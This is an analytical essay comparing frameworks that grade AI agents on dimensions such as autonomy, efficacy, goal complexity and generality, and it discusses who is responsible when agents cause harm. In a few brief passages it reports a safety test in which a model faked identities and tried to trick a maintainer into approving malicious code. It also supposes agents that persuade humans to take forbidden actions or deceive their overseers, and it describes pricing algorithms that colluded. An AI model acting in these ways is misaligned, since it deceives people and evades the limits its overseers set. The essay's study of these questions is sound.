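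This second component fills a gap in the list by Chan and colleagues. They say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. But such a robot acts without human mediation, so it scores high on directness of impact, and none of the other three characteristics on their list measures how confined its surroundings are. The OpenAI list describes the robot better, because the robot scores high on independent execution and low on environmental complexity.

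The OpenAI list also puts more weight on success. A program that runs unattended all night and usually fails at its task acts directly on the world, but it has little independent execution because it doesn't achieve its goals reliably. The failures may matter more to someone worried about harm, since a system that keeps sending the wrong payments needs attention even though it performs its task badly.

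Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from how well a system performs a task and from how general its capabilities are. This seems to conflict with one of their own components of agenticness, goal complexity, which includes the range of goals a system can achieve. A program that plays every board game can achieve a wider range of goals than one that plays only chess, and it is also more general. They also exclude consciousness, a human-like manner and self-chosen goals, which is easier to defend because a system can be highly agentic without any of them.

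Shavit and colleagues call agenticness a property rather than a category because they see no clear line between "agents" and existing AI systems. People often imagine an AI agent as something like HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, able to do almost anything, whereas GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. But Shavit and colleagues expected AI to keep progressing on every dimension of agenticness, so systems could gradually improve from GPT-4's level to HAL's without any step at which they became agents. They call systems with a high degree of agenticness "agentic AI systems" and use "agents" only because other people do.

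The lack of a clear line does not prove that there is no category. Becoming an adult is also gradual, yet the law sets an age for it. Their point holds up better as advice to regulators, who would have to choose a line because there is no clear one in the technology. It also suits their recommendations, since many of the precautions they discuss can become stricter as systems become more agentic.

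### One model, different scores

Most of the traits on the two governance lists describe a system's tasks, surroundings and supervision, whereas Ngo's describe how a system thinks. A model's scores can therefore change without further training if someone changes its tools or permissions. Shavit and colleagues point out that developers were already raising language models' scores this way. Letting a model run code helps it work independently, and letting it browse the web helps it adapt.

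Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as a model together with a harness (the instructions and guardrails it operates under), tools, and an environment that determines which files and systems it can reach. Its example is an assistant that files expenses after a business trip. Without tools, the model can read a receipt but cannot submit it. With access to expense software, it can complete the whole task, unless the harness requires the user to confirm before anything is submitted. Adding the software raises goal complexity, and removing the confirmation requirement raises directness of impact, even though the model stays the same.

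The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a similar point about supervision alone. Developers can choose how far a system acts without the user, even when its capabilities and environment are fixed, so its autonomy is a design decision.

Users also choose how much autonomy to give an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users let it proceed without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users who have had about 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Between autumn 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. This growth did not jump when new models came out, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause.

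The same data make it harder to say what counts as less supervision. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an action that takes effect before the user interrupts still counts as direct, however closely the user was watching.

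A score on either governance list describes a model in a particular setting. An evaluator who tests a model with few tools and strict permissions may give it a low score that a customer can quickly raise by adding tools or loosening permissions. The contrast with lists of mental abilities is not absolute, though. Chan and colleagues refer to a system's design or training when they define goal-directedness and long-term planning, and changing a permission leaves both largely as they were. Affordances, which are on Bengio and colleagues' list of mental abilities, depend on what actions are open to a system.

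### What an agent does in 2026

Both lists predate the agents now in use. Chan and colleagues' examples included AutoGPT, which chained calls to GPT-4 to pursue a goal on someone's computer, and ACT-1, a system still in development that was supposed to carry out any computer task from one command. They noted that language models could plan and reason poorly, and expected developers to overcome or ignore such limits.

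In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Amazon, which offers the model to its cloud customers, Fable 5 can work for days at a time in a harness such as Claude Code, planning its own approach, checking its progress against the goal and refining its work. In the terms of the two lists, these abilities amount to a high degree of underspecification, long-term planning and independent execution. Anthropic also says that the model stays focused across millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and uses its own notes to improve its results.

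Two of Anthropic's tests with games illustrate how models and their tools interact. Earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon, but Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, so an ability that once depended on the surrounding software had moved into the model. In the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to files for lasting notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it did for an earlier model, Opus 4.8. The same tool can therefore raise one model's score much more than another's, so scoring the model and the tools separately can't establish a system's agenticness.

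Directness of impact has risen less than one might expect from these abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic studied a sample of almost a million actions that Claude took through customers' software. It estimated that 73 per cent had a human involved in some way and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. The estimates predate Fable 5, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built. Still, it concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

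### Dividing responsibility

Often one company trains a model and another gives it tools, and a third party may set its task, so Shavit and colleagues distinguish three roles. The model developer trains the model and so broadly determines what it can do. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system, including its tools and interface. The user starts the system and gives it a goal. A company can have several roles and can share a role with other companies. In their example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI is the developer of GPT-4. It also runs the infrastructure on which another company builds an app, so both companies are deployers. The customer who wants to arrange a meeting is the user.

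"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, and the deployer could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and even the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others.

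Shavit and colleagues want to assign accountability mainly to give people an incentive to prevent harm efficiently. They want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. To decide who is accountable, they propose that society agree on basic practices for each role, so that people can see after an accident who departed from them.

The components of agenticness help show what those practices must handle. When a system works through a long task on its own, rare errors add up. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time, so a deployer who tests the steps one by one can overestimate the system's reliability. Fixed restrictions may also stop working as agenticness increases, since an agent that cannot take a forbidden action itself might email a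 person and persuade them to take it.

How agentic a system is does not determine who should be responsible for the harm it causes. Shavit and colleagues consider an agent that makes medical diagnoses. In a hospital, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it. If a company sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool, more should perhaps fall on the company, even though the agent could be equally agentic in both cases.

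### The objection from human responsibility

Some critics think that talk of AI agency helps people avoid responsibility. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, coined the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people whose decisions make AI systems what they are. They discuss another writer's example of a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. That writer thought nobody could justly be held responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio answer that designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles. The researcher Daniel Leufer likewise counts "AI has agency" among the myths about AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Debunking 8 harmful myths about AI*, he objects that the myth dilutes accountability when AI does harm and hides the human labour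 behind it.

Chan and colleagues share these concerns but draw the opposite conclusion. They separate agency from responsibility, and they compare AI developers and operators to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is also an agent. They also think denying AI agency is itself harmful, because people who rule it out will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to a machine. They want to look beyond individual developers to the commercial pressure and company culture behind their decisions.

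Part of the dispute is about control. Johnson and Verdicchio write that the humans who design computational artefacts control their behaviour. Chan and colleagues quote this claim and reject it. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that the behaviour can be unpredictable but argue that software and hardware limit it. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner will not climb the walls, and a chess robot cannot stab anyone unless somebody has given it an arm. The argument is convincing for vacuum cleaners but much less so for a coding agent that can run any command on a computer, since whoever gave it that ability cannot have foreseen every use. They still chose to give it, so Johnson and Verdicchio can be right about responsibility even if Chan and colleagues are right about control.

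The comparison with negligent hiring only partly supports Shavit and colleagues' demand for at least one accountable party. An employer is liable for negligent hiring only if it was careless, for example by skipping background checks. A company that had tested its system sensibly could deny that it was careless, and the victim could not sue the software as they could an employee. The comparison therefore shows that a human can be responsible for an agent's actions, but not that one always will be.

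In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle raise a deeper objection to both lists. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people grant one another, tied to who is accountable for what, rather than a quantity inside a model. They therefore consider it nonsensical to say that a model's agency is "increasing", and convenient for companies that want to blame their products, a practice they call "agency washing". This objection leaves much of what the lists describe intact. For example, whether a human approves a payment before it goes through is a fact about how people have arranged their work, and anyone can check it without using the word "agency". The objection applies more strongly to the term "increasingly agentic", which does suggest that the change is happening in the machine.

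Companies have tried to shift blame in this way with simple systems too. Sookman (2024) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A chatbot that answers questions about fares scores low on most of the traits on either list, so a company can make this excuse even if no one has measured a high degree of agency in its system.

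Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or whether the harm was foreseeable. A developer, a deployer and a user can also still argue in court over which of them should have prevented the harm.

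## Grading each dimension and drawing a profile

Anyone scoring a new system on the two 2023 governance lists has to invent most of the scale. Chan and colleagues define each characteristic as a matter of degree but do not describe any specific levels. Shavit and colleagues give one lower and one higher example for each component of agenticness, but no intermediate examples.

Two later accounts describe a system by its agency profile, the set of its scores on all the dimensions, without adding the scores up. In *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung describes minimal and high forms of five dimensions so that researchers can compare AI systems with one another and with animals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who write for developers and policymakers, define six numbered levels for each of four dimensions.

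### Five dimensions, from minimal to high

Dung compares this approach to recent work on animal consciousness, which also uses several dimensions instead of one overall level.

Goal-directedness has the lowest entry requirement. A system has it minimally if it seeks out certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them when something disturbs them. Following Dennett, Dung takes this to mean only that ascribing the goal helps an observer predict, understand or control the behaviour. Bacteria qualify because they reliably avoid harmful substances, and so does a chess program that is easier to understand if one assumes it wants the opponent's queen. A table and a pocket calculator do not. The high form requires a system to represent how good various outcomes are, represent separately which actions lead to them, and choose by combining the two. A system that runs on habit has only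 learned which actions tend to be rewarded. Psychologists can tell these apart, for example, by training a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. The rat will press less if it is acting for the sake of the food, and will carry on if it presses out of habit.

A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting on its own. A television does nothing until someone switches it on, and ChatGPT does nothing until someone sends a prompt, so Dung gives neither any autonomy. Animals and AI-controlled characters in a video game can start moving without being prompted. A highly autonomous system's behaviour also depends more on learning than on what evolution or a designer built in. Cats are an example, because they acquire new preferences over their lifetime.

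Efficacy is Dung's version of what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact, the ability to affect the world without a human in between. A plain language model has none, because it only produces text for a person to act on. Efficacy is low if the AI controls something while a person supervises and corrects it, or if it acts only in a virtual world. It is high if the AI can act successfully on the physical world without help or monitoring. Animals can do this, and robots might. People with locked-in syndrome, whom Bengio and colleagues also discuss, lack efficacy on this definition but are still agents because they score high on the other four dimensions.

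For planning, Dung adopts Chan and colleagues' definition but adds a requirement that rules out the climate model. A planner must have learned that an outcome can be worth reaching because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning agents meet this requirement because they are trained to maximize their total reward, not just the next one. Clever animals such as scrub jays also meet it. Among systems that meet it, those that can plan coherently further ahead score higher.

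Intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, is the most demanding dimension. Dung holds that a system has it if it has beliefs and can think about its reasons as reasons, endorsing or rejecting them. By beliefs he means information that the system can combine with other information and with different desires, and correct in light of new evidence. Humans can reflect on their reasons in this way, and perhaps some intelligent animals can too. Dung leaves open whether a system could have intentional agency in another way.

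None of the five dimensions presupposes consciousness. Dung argues that if any did, judgements about agency would be as contested as those about consciousness. He also holds that a system with no goal-directedness scores zero on the other four.

### Determinacy and informativeness

Dung defends these dimensions on the grounds that they are useful, and claims six virtues for the account that many rivals may lack. It applies to agents whether they evolved or were engineered, and whatever they are made of. It gives agency its own role in explanations, so the word is not just a synonym for intelligence or sentience. It also fits established usage, and is determinate and informative.

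Some of these criteria are easy to meet. Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test also covers evolved and engineered systems, and a list that takes each item from an existing theory of agency will fit how theorists use the word. The value of a graded list depends more on how determinate and informative it is.

An account is determinate if, for most kinds of beings, there is a fact about whether they are agents and to what degree, ideally one that researchers can find evidence for. Dung suggests evidence for each dimension. For example, AlphaGo simulates how a game might continue, so it must have some ability to plan. A chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations cannot plan very far ahead. Researchers could look for intentionality by using the tests of self-reflection they already use on animals, or by examining a model's internal representations.

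This is enough to tell the extremes apart, but the middle of each scale is harder to grade. For example, a company might schedule a coding agent to look for bugs in its software every night and fix them on its live servers. Nobody prompts the agent each night, but someone wrote the schedule. Dung counts video-game characters as self-starting although someone has to launch the game, which suggests that the agent is self-starting too. But then it is less obvious why a chatbot isn't, since a single prompt can set off hours of work in a current system. The difference seems to be how often a person has to step in, and Dung doesn't say where the cutoff is.

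The agent's efficacy is also unclear. Nobody monitors the agent, which points to a high score, but a high score requires acting on the physical world. A low score covers virtual environments such as games, and a company's live servers fit neither description.

Even minimal goal-directedness is debatable for language models. Dung thinks the best way to predict the behavior of a sufficiently complex model is to ascribe to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But he denies that a calculator has the goal of calculating correctly, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. It is also hard to see what state a plain language model maintains when it produces text.

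The claim that a profile is informative is the stronger of the two. A profile can describe in more detail than a yes or a no how the agency of humans, animals and AI systems differs. For example, it can record that a cat acts on the physical world and AlphaGo does not, while AlphaGo looks many moves ahead. However, adding a sixth dimension, such as memory, would add still more detail, so informativeness alone cannot show that these five are the right ones. A score can also hide information. A language model has learned almost everything it knows, which is part of what high autonomy requires, but it scores zero on autonomy, the same as a television, because it waits for a prompt.

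Dung applies the dimensions to two questions that simply calling a system an agent would not help much with. The first is whether an AI might seek power. A system without autonomy or efficacy seems safer, because people have to start it or act on its behalf and can stop doing so. Dung adds that this is no guarantee, since the system might deceive those people or find ways to become more independent. The second question is whether agency could make a being matter morally even if it feels nothing, as some philosophers think. Dung doesn't take a position, but the dimensions help to state the view precisely. An ability to plan would give a system long-term interests, and an ability to reflect on those interests and endorse them might be what makes them matter morally.

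### Six levels for each dimension

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derived their dimensions by comparing seven definitions of an agent from computer science, including Franklin and Graesser's. They found autonomy, efficacy and the pursuit of goals in all seven. They concede that generality is not explicit in every one, but researchers on advanced AI have long been interested in it. In the levels below, which cover three of the dimensions, the principal is whoever the system works for.

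| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of automated tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
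| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
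| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets underspecified ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for cars. At level 2 of the car scale, a car combines several automated functions but the driver must remain engaged. At level 4 the car needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. These levels work for cars because driving is one familiar job. A general assistant has no fixed set of tasks, so it is unclear how to count "the majority of tasks" at level 3 of the autonomy scale. Suppose a coding agent plans, writes and tests a program, and its user decides whether to release it. The agent does three of the four tasks, which is a majority, but if planning, writing and testing count as a single task, it does one of two, which is not.

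Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale builds on a scheme by Morris and colleagues, who distinguished only narrow from general systems but graded performance separately, from the level of an unskilled human to better than all humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, notes that Morris and colleagues set a minimum performance across tasks, while the newer scale grades how many tasks a system masters and how diverse they are. The newer scale has more steps but no fixed standard of performance. A language model might translate, give advice and write code, all at a beginner's level, and the scale doesn't specify whether that counts as mastery.

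Goal complexity has no ready-made scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which is harder if the route is longer, if there are more choices at each junction, or if one has to reach several places in a particular order. They suggest measuring complexity by counting the steps in the plans that a system reliably carries out and comparing them with what people need for similar tasks. They also suggest measuring the length of the shortest possible description of the goal, or the computing resources needed to achieve it.

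These measures can give different results for the same goal. Winning at Go takes only a few words to describe, but the game has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, so a Go program's goal is very simple by one measure and very complex by another. The measures also don't always distinguish the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel loosely match both level 3 and level 4 with NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find.

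### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score an agent's efficacy with a matrix of impact and environment, because efficacy depends on how much the agent can change its environment and how much that environment matters to people. An agent with constrained impact makes small, local and temporary changes. One with intermediate impact makes substantial and lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact comes close to full control. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the real world only through people. In a physical environment, it acts directly on tangible objects.

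| Impact | Simulated (1) | Mediated (2) | Physical (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate (2) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive (3) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the numbers in brackets, which are not in the original, every score outside the top row equals impact plus environment minus 1. An agent with intermediate impact in a mediated environment gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and one with comprehensive impact in a physical environment gets 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Systems that only observe get 0 everywhere because they have no direct influence.

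Adding the two numbers makes a step in impact count as much as a step in environment. A robot that can only nudge boxes around a warehouse scores 3, the same as a program that fully controls a simulated world. Multiplying the numbers would be just as simple but would rank agents differently. The robot and the program would still tie at 3, but an agent with intermediate impact that works through people would move ahead of both, with 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplication would also make the exception for observers unnecessary, since zero times anything is zero. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't argue for one rule over the other, but they call the scores heuristics and say that the weights may need adjusting and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

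A more practical problem is that the matrix has no column for what many current agents do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy by contrasting a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that carries out trades worth millions. The trading system doesn't work through people or handle tangible objects, so its environment is neither mediated nor physical. The same is true of an agent that deletes a company's database. Dung's scale had the same gap for the nightly coding agent, and in this matrix the choice of column changes the score by one.

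To measure impact more exactly, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how much an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. Impact would be constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above that. They don't explain why the boundaries fall at thirds. Empowerment also measures effects on the agent, not on other people. An agent that sends a ruinous email and never learns what happened has had a large impact that doesn't affect anything it perceives.

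### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply their scales to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves alone, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It pursues a single goal in one simulated game. ChatGPT-3.5 can do many kinds of task, but someone has to ask for each one and check the answer, and it affects the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools can carry out longer sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. A Waymo car drives without human control, although it may request help from remote staff in unusual cases. It balances safety, speed and comfort, and its actions on the road are often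 irreversible.

The profiles show differences that a single label would hide. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but less general, and the car has more efficacy than Claude but a narrower range. Whether the profiles can also support an overall ranking is a separate question.

Raters who accept the same definitions could still dispute some of the scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that AlphaGo has "complete mastery" of its domain but give it only constrained impact, because it cannot change the rules of Go. Another rater might count mastery of the game as comprehensive impact within it, which would raise AlphaGo's efficacy from 1 to 3. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 3 for goal complexity, a level that requires breaking complex goals into subgoals. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it lacks the reasoning to do this when the goals are complex enough, so another rater could give it a 2.

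Scores also depend heavily on how an author defines the dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT as partially autonomous because they consider what it does after receiving a prompt, while Dung, who considers whether it needs a prompt, rates it as having no autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel plot each profile as a four-sided figure with one corner per dimension. These drawings can also mislead, because readers may take a bigger figure to mean a more agentic system, but the area depends on the order of the axes. If the scores around the figure are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, its area is ½ × (*a* + *c*) × (*b* + *d*). With the dimensions in the order of the table, AlphaGo's area is ½ × 5 × 2 = 5. If efficacy and goal complexity swap places, the same scores give an area of ½ × 4 × 3 = 6.

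### Scoring newer agents

The two language models, ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), are old. A version of the framework appeared in *Nature* in August 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), that version profiles the same four systems and still offers no usable quantitative measures.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) places some newer agents at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale, which measures only autonomy. These agents send emails, run commands on a computer and manage files without help, but level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a task is beyond it and hand control to a human. An agent that carries on with a task because it doesn't notice its limits therefore stays at level 2. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the same behaviour could count towards a higher level, because the agent acts with less input from its principal. Both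 scales have six levels, from no autonomy to full autonomy, but level 2 means different things on each.

Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 model that can work for days at a time, shows another limit of the four scales. Its autonomy grade would depend on whether the user has kept manual approval on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already has a 4 for goal complexity, and a 5 requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit. Unless Fable 5 can do that, it would also get a 4, and the scale would not reflect the progress from short sequences of actions to days of work.

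Because a system's scores can change with its tools and setting, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regularly reassessing each deployment. They leave open how much an agent can change before it counts as a different agent that needs a new profile.

### Sorting agency into kinds

Other writers divide agency into types. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, treats each dimension as a choice between two categories: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This makes eight combinations. Three are conventional, such as the collective, legal, non-human agency of a corporation, which can sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Three are contested, including the moral agency of whole nations. The two controversial ones would apply to a single AI system, as a legal or a moral agent.

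Fourie treats legal agency as separate from what profiles measure. He begins with a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. A profile could record how independently the model acted and how complex its goal was, but even a higher score would not settle whether the model had any legal duties. A corporation has legal agency because the law grants it, regardless of how well the corporation can plan. Fourie suggests that legal agency for AI might one day add a layer of accountability, without replacing the responsibility of the companies involved.

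Some kinds of agency come in degrees, so the contrast between kinds and degrees is only partial. Children have legal rights but, as Fourie points out, less legal agency than adults, since they generally cannot make contracts.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, distinguishes computational, social and legal dimensions of AI agency. The computational dimension is the ability to decide, plan and learn without continuous instruction, which is roughly what the profiles grade. The social dimension is an agent's capacity to influence the people and machines around it, and the legal dimension is its possible status as a bearer of rights and duties. Profiles of individual systems can easily miss the social dimension. In Germany's petrol market, for example, pricing algorithms independently learned to keep prices high together. Each would presumably score low on generality and goal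 complexity, and no single profile would reveal the collusion.

Grades can also define types of system. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, score systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, four about how a system thinks and four about how it operates in its surroundings. They add up the scores in each group and count a total of 6 or more as high, so the combinations of high and low totals give four types. In February 2025, Microsoft's Copilot Agents scored 5 for thinking and 6 for operating, which made them "task agents". OpenAI's Operator, which fills in forms on websites, scored 8 and 6, which made it a "complex agent".

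Some of these scores were informed estimates, because companies had not published enough about their products, and Wissuchek and Zschech acknowledge that the method is subjective. A different judgment on one score can change a system's type. Copilot Agents got 2 points for running continuously. A rater who thought they ran in separate sessions would give them 1, which would make them "simple agents", the same type as an ordinary chatbot.

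### Measures, steps and raters

Researchers have no agreed way to measure most of these dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating metrics remains "a significant undertaking", and the proposals so far differ. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) derives an agent's autonomy from the complexity of the tasks it can complete. It breaks a record of the agent's actions into nested steps and measures a task's complexity by the number of steps in it. In a check on sampled pairs of tasks, the resulting complexity ranking held up in 82.6 per cent of comparisons. The method produces numbers, but it makes autonomy depend on something very close to goal complexity, which the four-part profile scores separately.

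The dimensions in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) are how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it holds on to a goal. The paper proposes measuring them by finding corresponding patterns of activity inside the neural network, which might also let developers adjust them. This could help in assessing a system's goals, which are often ambiguous from its behaviour. The method is less suited to efficacy, which depends partly on tools and permissions outside the model.

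The levels also form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distance between them. Going from level 1 to 2 of autonomy means automating a few more tasks, while going from 4 to 5 means giving up oversight altogether. Even the order is uncertain in places. Level 5 of goal complexity combines generating goals without limit with interpreting underspecified ones, but chatbots routinely interpret vague requests without being close to generating goals without limit.

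Neither Dung nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report whether two people who score the same system independently would agree. Related studies suggest that agreement depends on what people are rating. They often measure it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), three raters used a five-level scale to sort software developers' survey answers by how much AI autonomy the developers would accept, and their alpha was 0.93. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks directly. Their alpha was 0.54 for how far current AI could automate a task and 0.51 for the level of human agency feasible in it, even though the researchers had arranged extra reviews to limit disagreement. Scoring an AI agent is probably more like the experts' job, because a rater has to judge what a system can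 do and not just interpret what someone wrote.

A test would take fairly little effort. Several people could receive the same documentation, tools and permissions for a dozen agents and score the agents independently. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 of autonomy would be a good place to start, because *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, already uses level 3 as a condition for inclusion.

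## Whether the dimensions are separate

Even if two raters agreed on every score, a profile could mislead by recording one trait under two names. It could also list traits that always rise and fall together, so that the extra scores add no information. It therefore matters whether the dimensions are separate, but "separate" can mean three things.

Two traits can be separate in meaning, in how they vary across systems, or in whether one can be changed without the other. In cars, for example, engine power and fuel consumption differ in meaning. They also don't always rise together across cars, since some powerful cars use less fuel than some weak ones. But an owner who fits a bigger engine to a particular car will usually raise both, so the two are not separately adjustable. Likewise, traits of AI systems could differ in meaning but always rise and fall together across existing systems, or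 they could vary separately across systems even though no one can change just one of them in a given system.

Someone who only wants to score systems consistently needs the dimensions to differ in meaning. But a developer who wants to reduce an agent's autonomy while keeping its ability to plan must be able to adjust the two separately, and that they can be is a much stronger claim.

### The robot that moves at random

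Dung makes the most explicit claims about meaning. He holds that goal-directedness is the most basic of his five dimensions and that the other four (autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality) presuppose it. This is easy to accept for planning and for intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, because a system without goals has nothing to plan for and no reason to do one thing rather than another. It is harder to accept for autonomy and efficacy. Dung imagines a robot that moves entirely at random. Nobody steers it, and its movements affect its surroundings, so strictly speaking it behaves autonomously and efficaciously. He still gives it zero on both dimensions, because its behaviour has no systematic purpose and real independence "arguably" requires goals of one's own.

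For efficacy, this verdict follows from the definition, since Dung counts only the effects of goal-directed behaviour. Directness of impact, the trait he borrowed from Chan and colleagues, does not require goals, so the random robot could score high on it. A safety inspector might prefer that trait, because a heavy robot can injure people without having goals. Dung defines autonomy as functioning without intentional intervention from outside. This definition doesn't mention goals, so he needs the further argument about real independence. He has shown that a system without goals is not an agent, but it doesn't follow that such a system has no independence or no effects.

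Dung claims that the other four dimensions are independent in meaning, so a system could score high on any of them and low on the rest. Examples are easy to find for most combinations. A chess program that has learned by playing itself can plan many moves ahead but does nothing until someone enters a move. A robot that carries boxes can act on the physical world without looking ahead. A being that reflects on its reasons but cannot think beyond the next few seconds is harder to picture, but Dung's claim requires only that such a being be possible.

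Dung makes the dimensions somewhat more independent by defining them carefully. The philosopher Patrick Butlin had argued that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons, because they represent what their actions will lead to and how good the results would be. Dung replies that this ability already belongs to the high form of goal-directedness, and he reserves intentionality for something more demanding, so that a single ability doesn't raise two scores. Learning is still a requirement for both high autonomy and planning. A system could learn a great deal without learning to plan, so the two dimensions remain distinct, but a rater will often use the same evidence for both.

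Dung also observes that all living things, even bacteria, have at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so in nature the three always occur together. Only machines can have some of them without the rest. On Dung's account, for example, a plain language model has the goal of predicting text but no autonomy or efficacy. This is a good reason to use several dimensions for AI, even if biologists could manage with fewer.

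### Overlapping definitions

Chan and colleagues left autonomy off their list because they thought it combined several traits. In their terms, it corresponds most closely to directness of impact but also overlaps with underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning. To distinguish autonomy from agency, they cite the factory robots described earlier, which they call highly autonomous but not agents.

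Whether a robot that repeats a programmed weld all night is autonomous depends on the definition. Chan and colleagues use the roboticist George Bekey's definition, the ability to operate without a human operator for a long time, which makes the robot highly autonomous. But they also quote Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. By that definition, the robot is barely autonomous. Dung, who draws on the same textbook for his high form of autonomy, would not rate it highly either. So the example shows that agency is separate from the ability to run unattended, but not that it is separate from autonomy in every sense.

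The robot is better evidence that the dimensions are separate in practice. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, it might get a 4 for autonomy, because it does all its tasks alone under factory conditions, and a 3 for efficacy, because it makes small changes to physical objects. It would get only a 1 for generality and perhaps a 1 for goal complexity, which nobody could predict from the two higher scores.

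Shavit and colleagues have the opposite problem. They treat generality as separate from agenticness, but their goal complexity component counts the range of goals a system can achieve, which brings generality back in. Their environmental complexity component does the same. A chess program that learned every other board game would score higher on both components and on generality in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

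Shavit and colleagues could answer that generality causes agenticness without being part of it, since they say that becoming more general may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in some contexts. That answer fits a model that learns chemistry and can then run experiments in a laboratory. It doesn't fit the range of goals a system can achieve, because achieving a wider range of goals is much of what it means to be more general.

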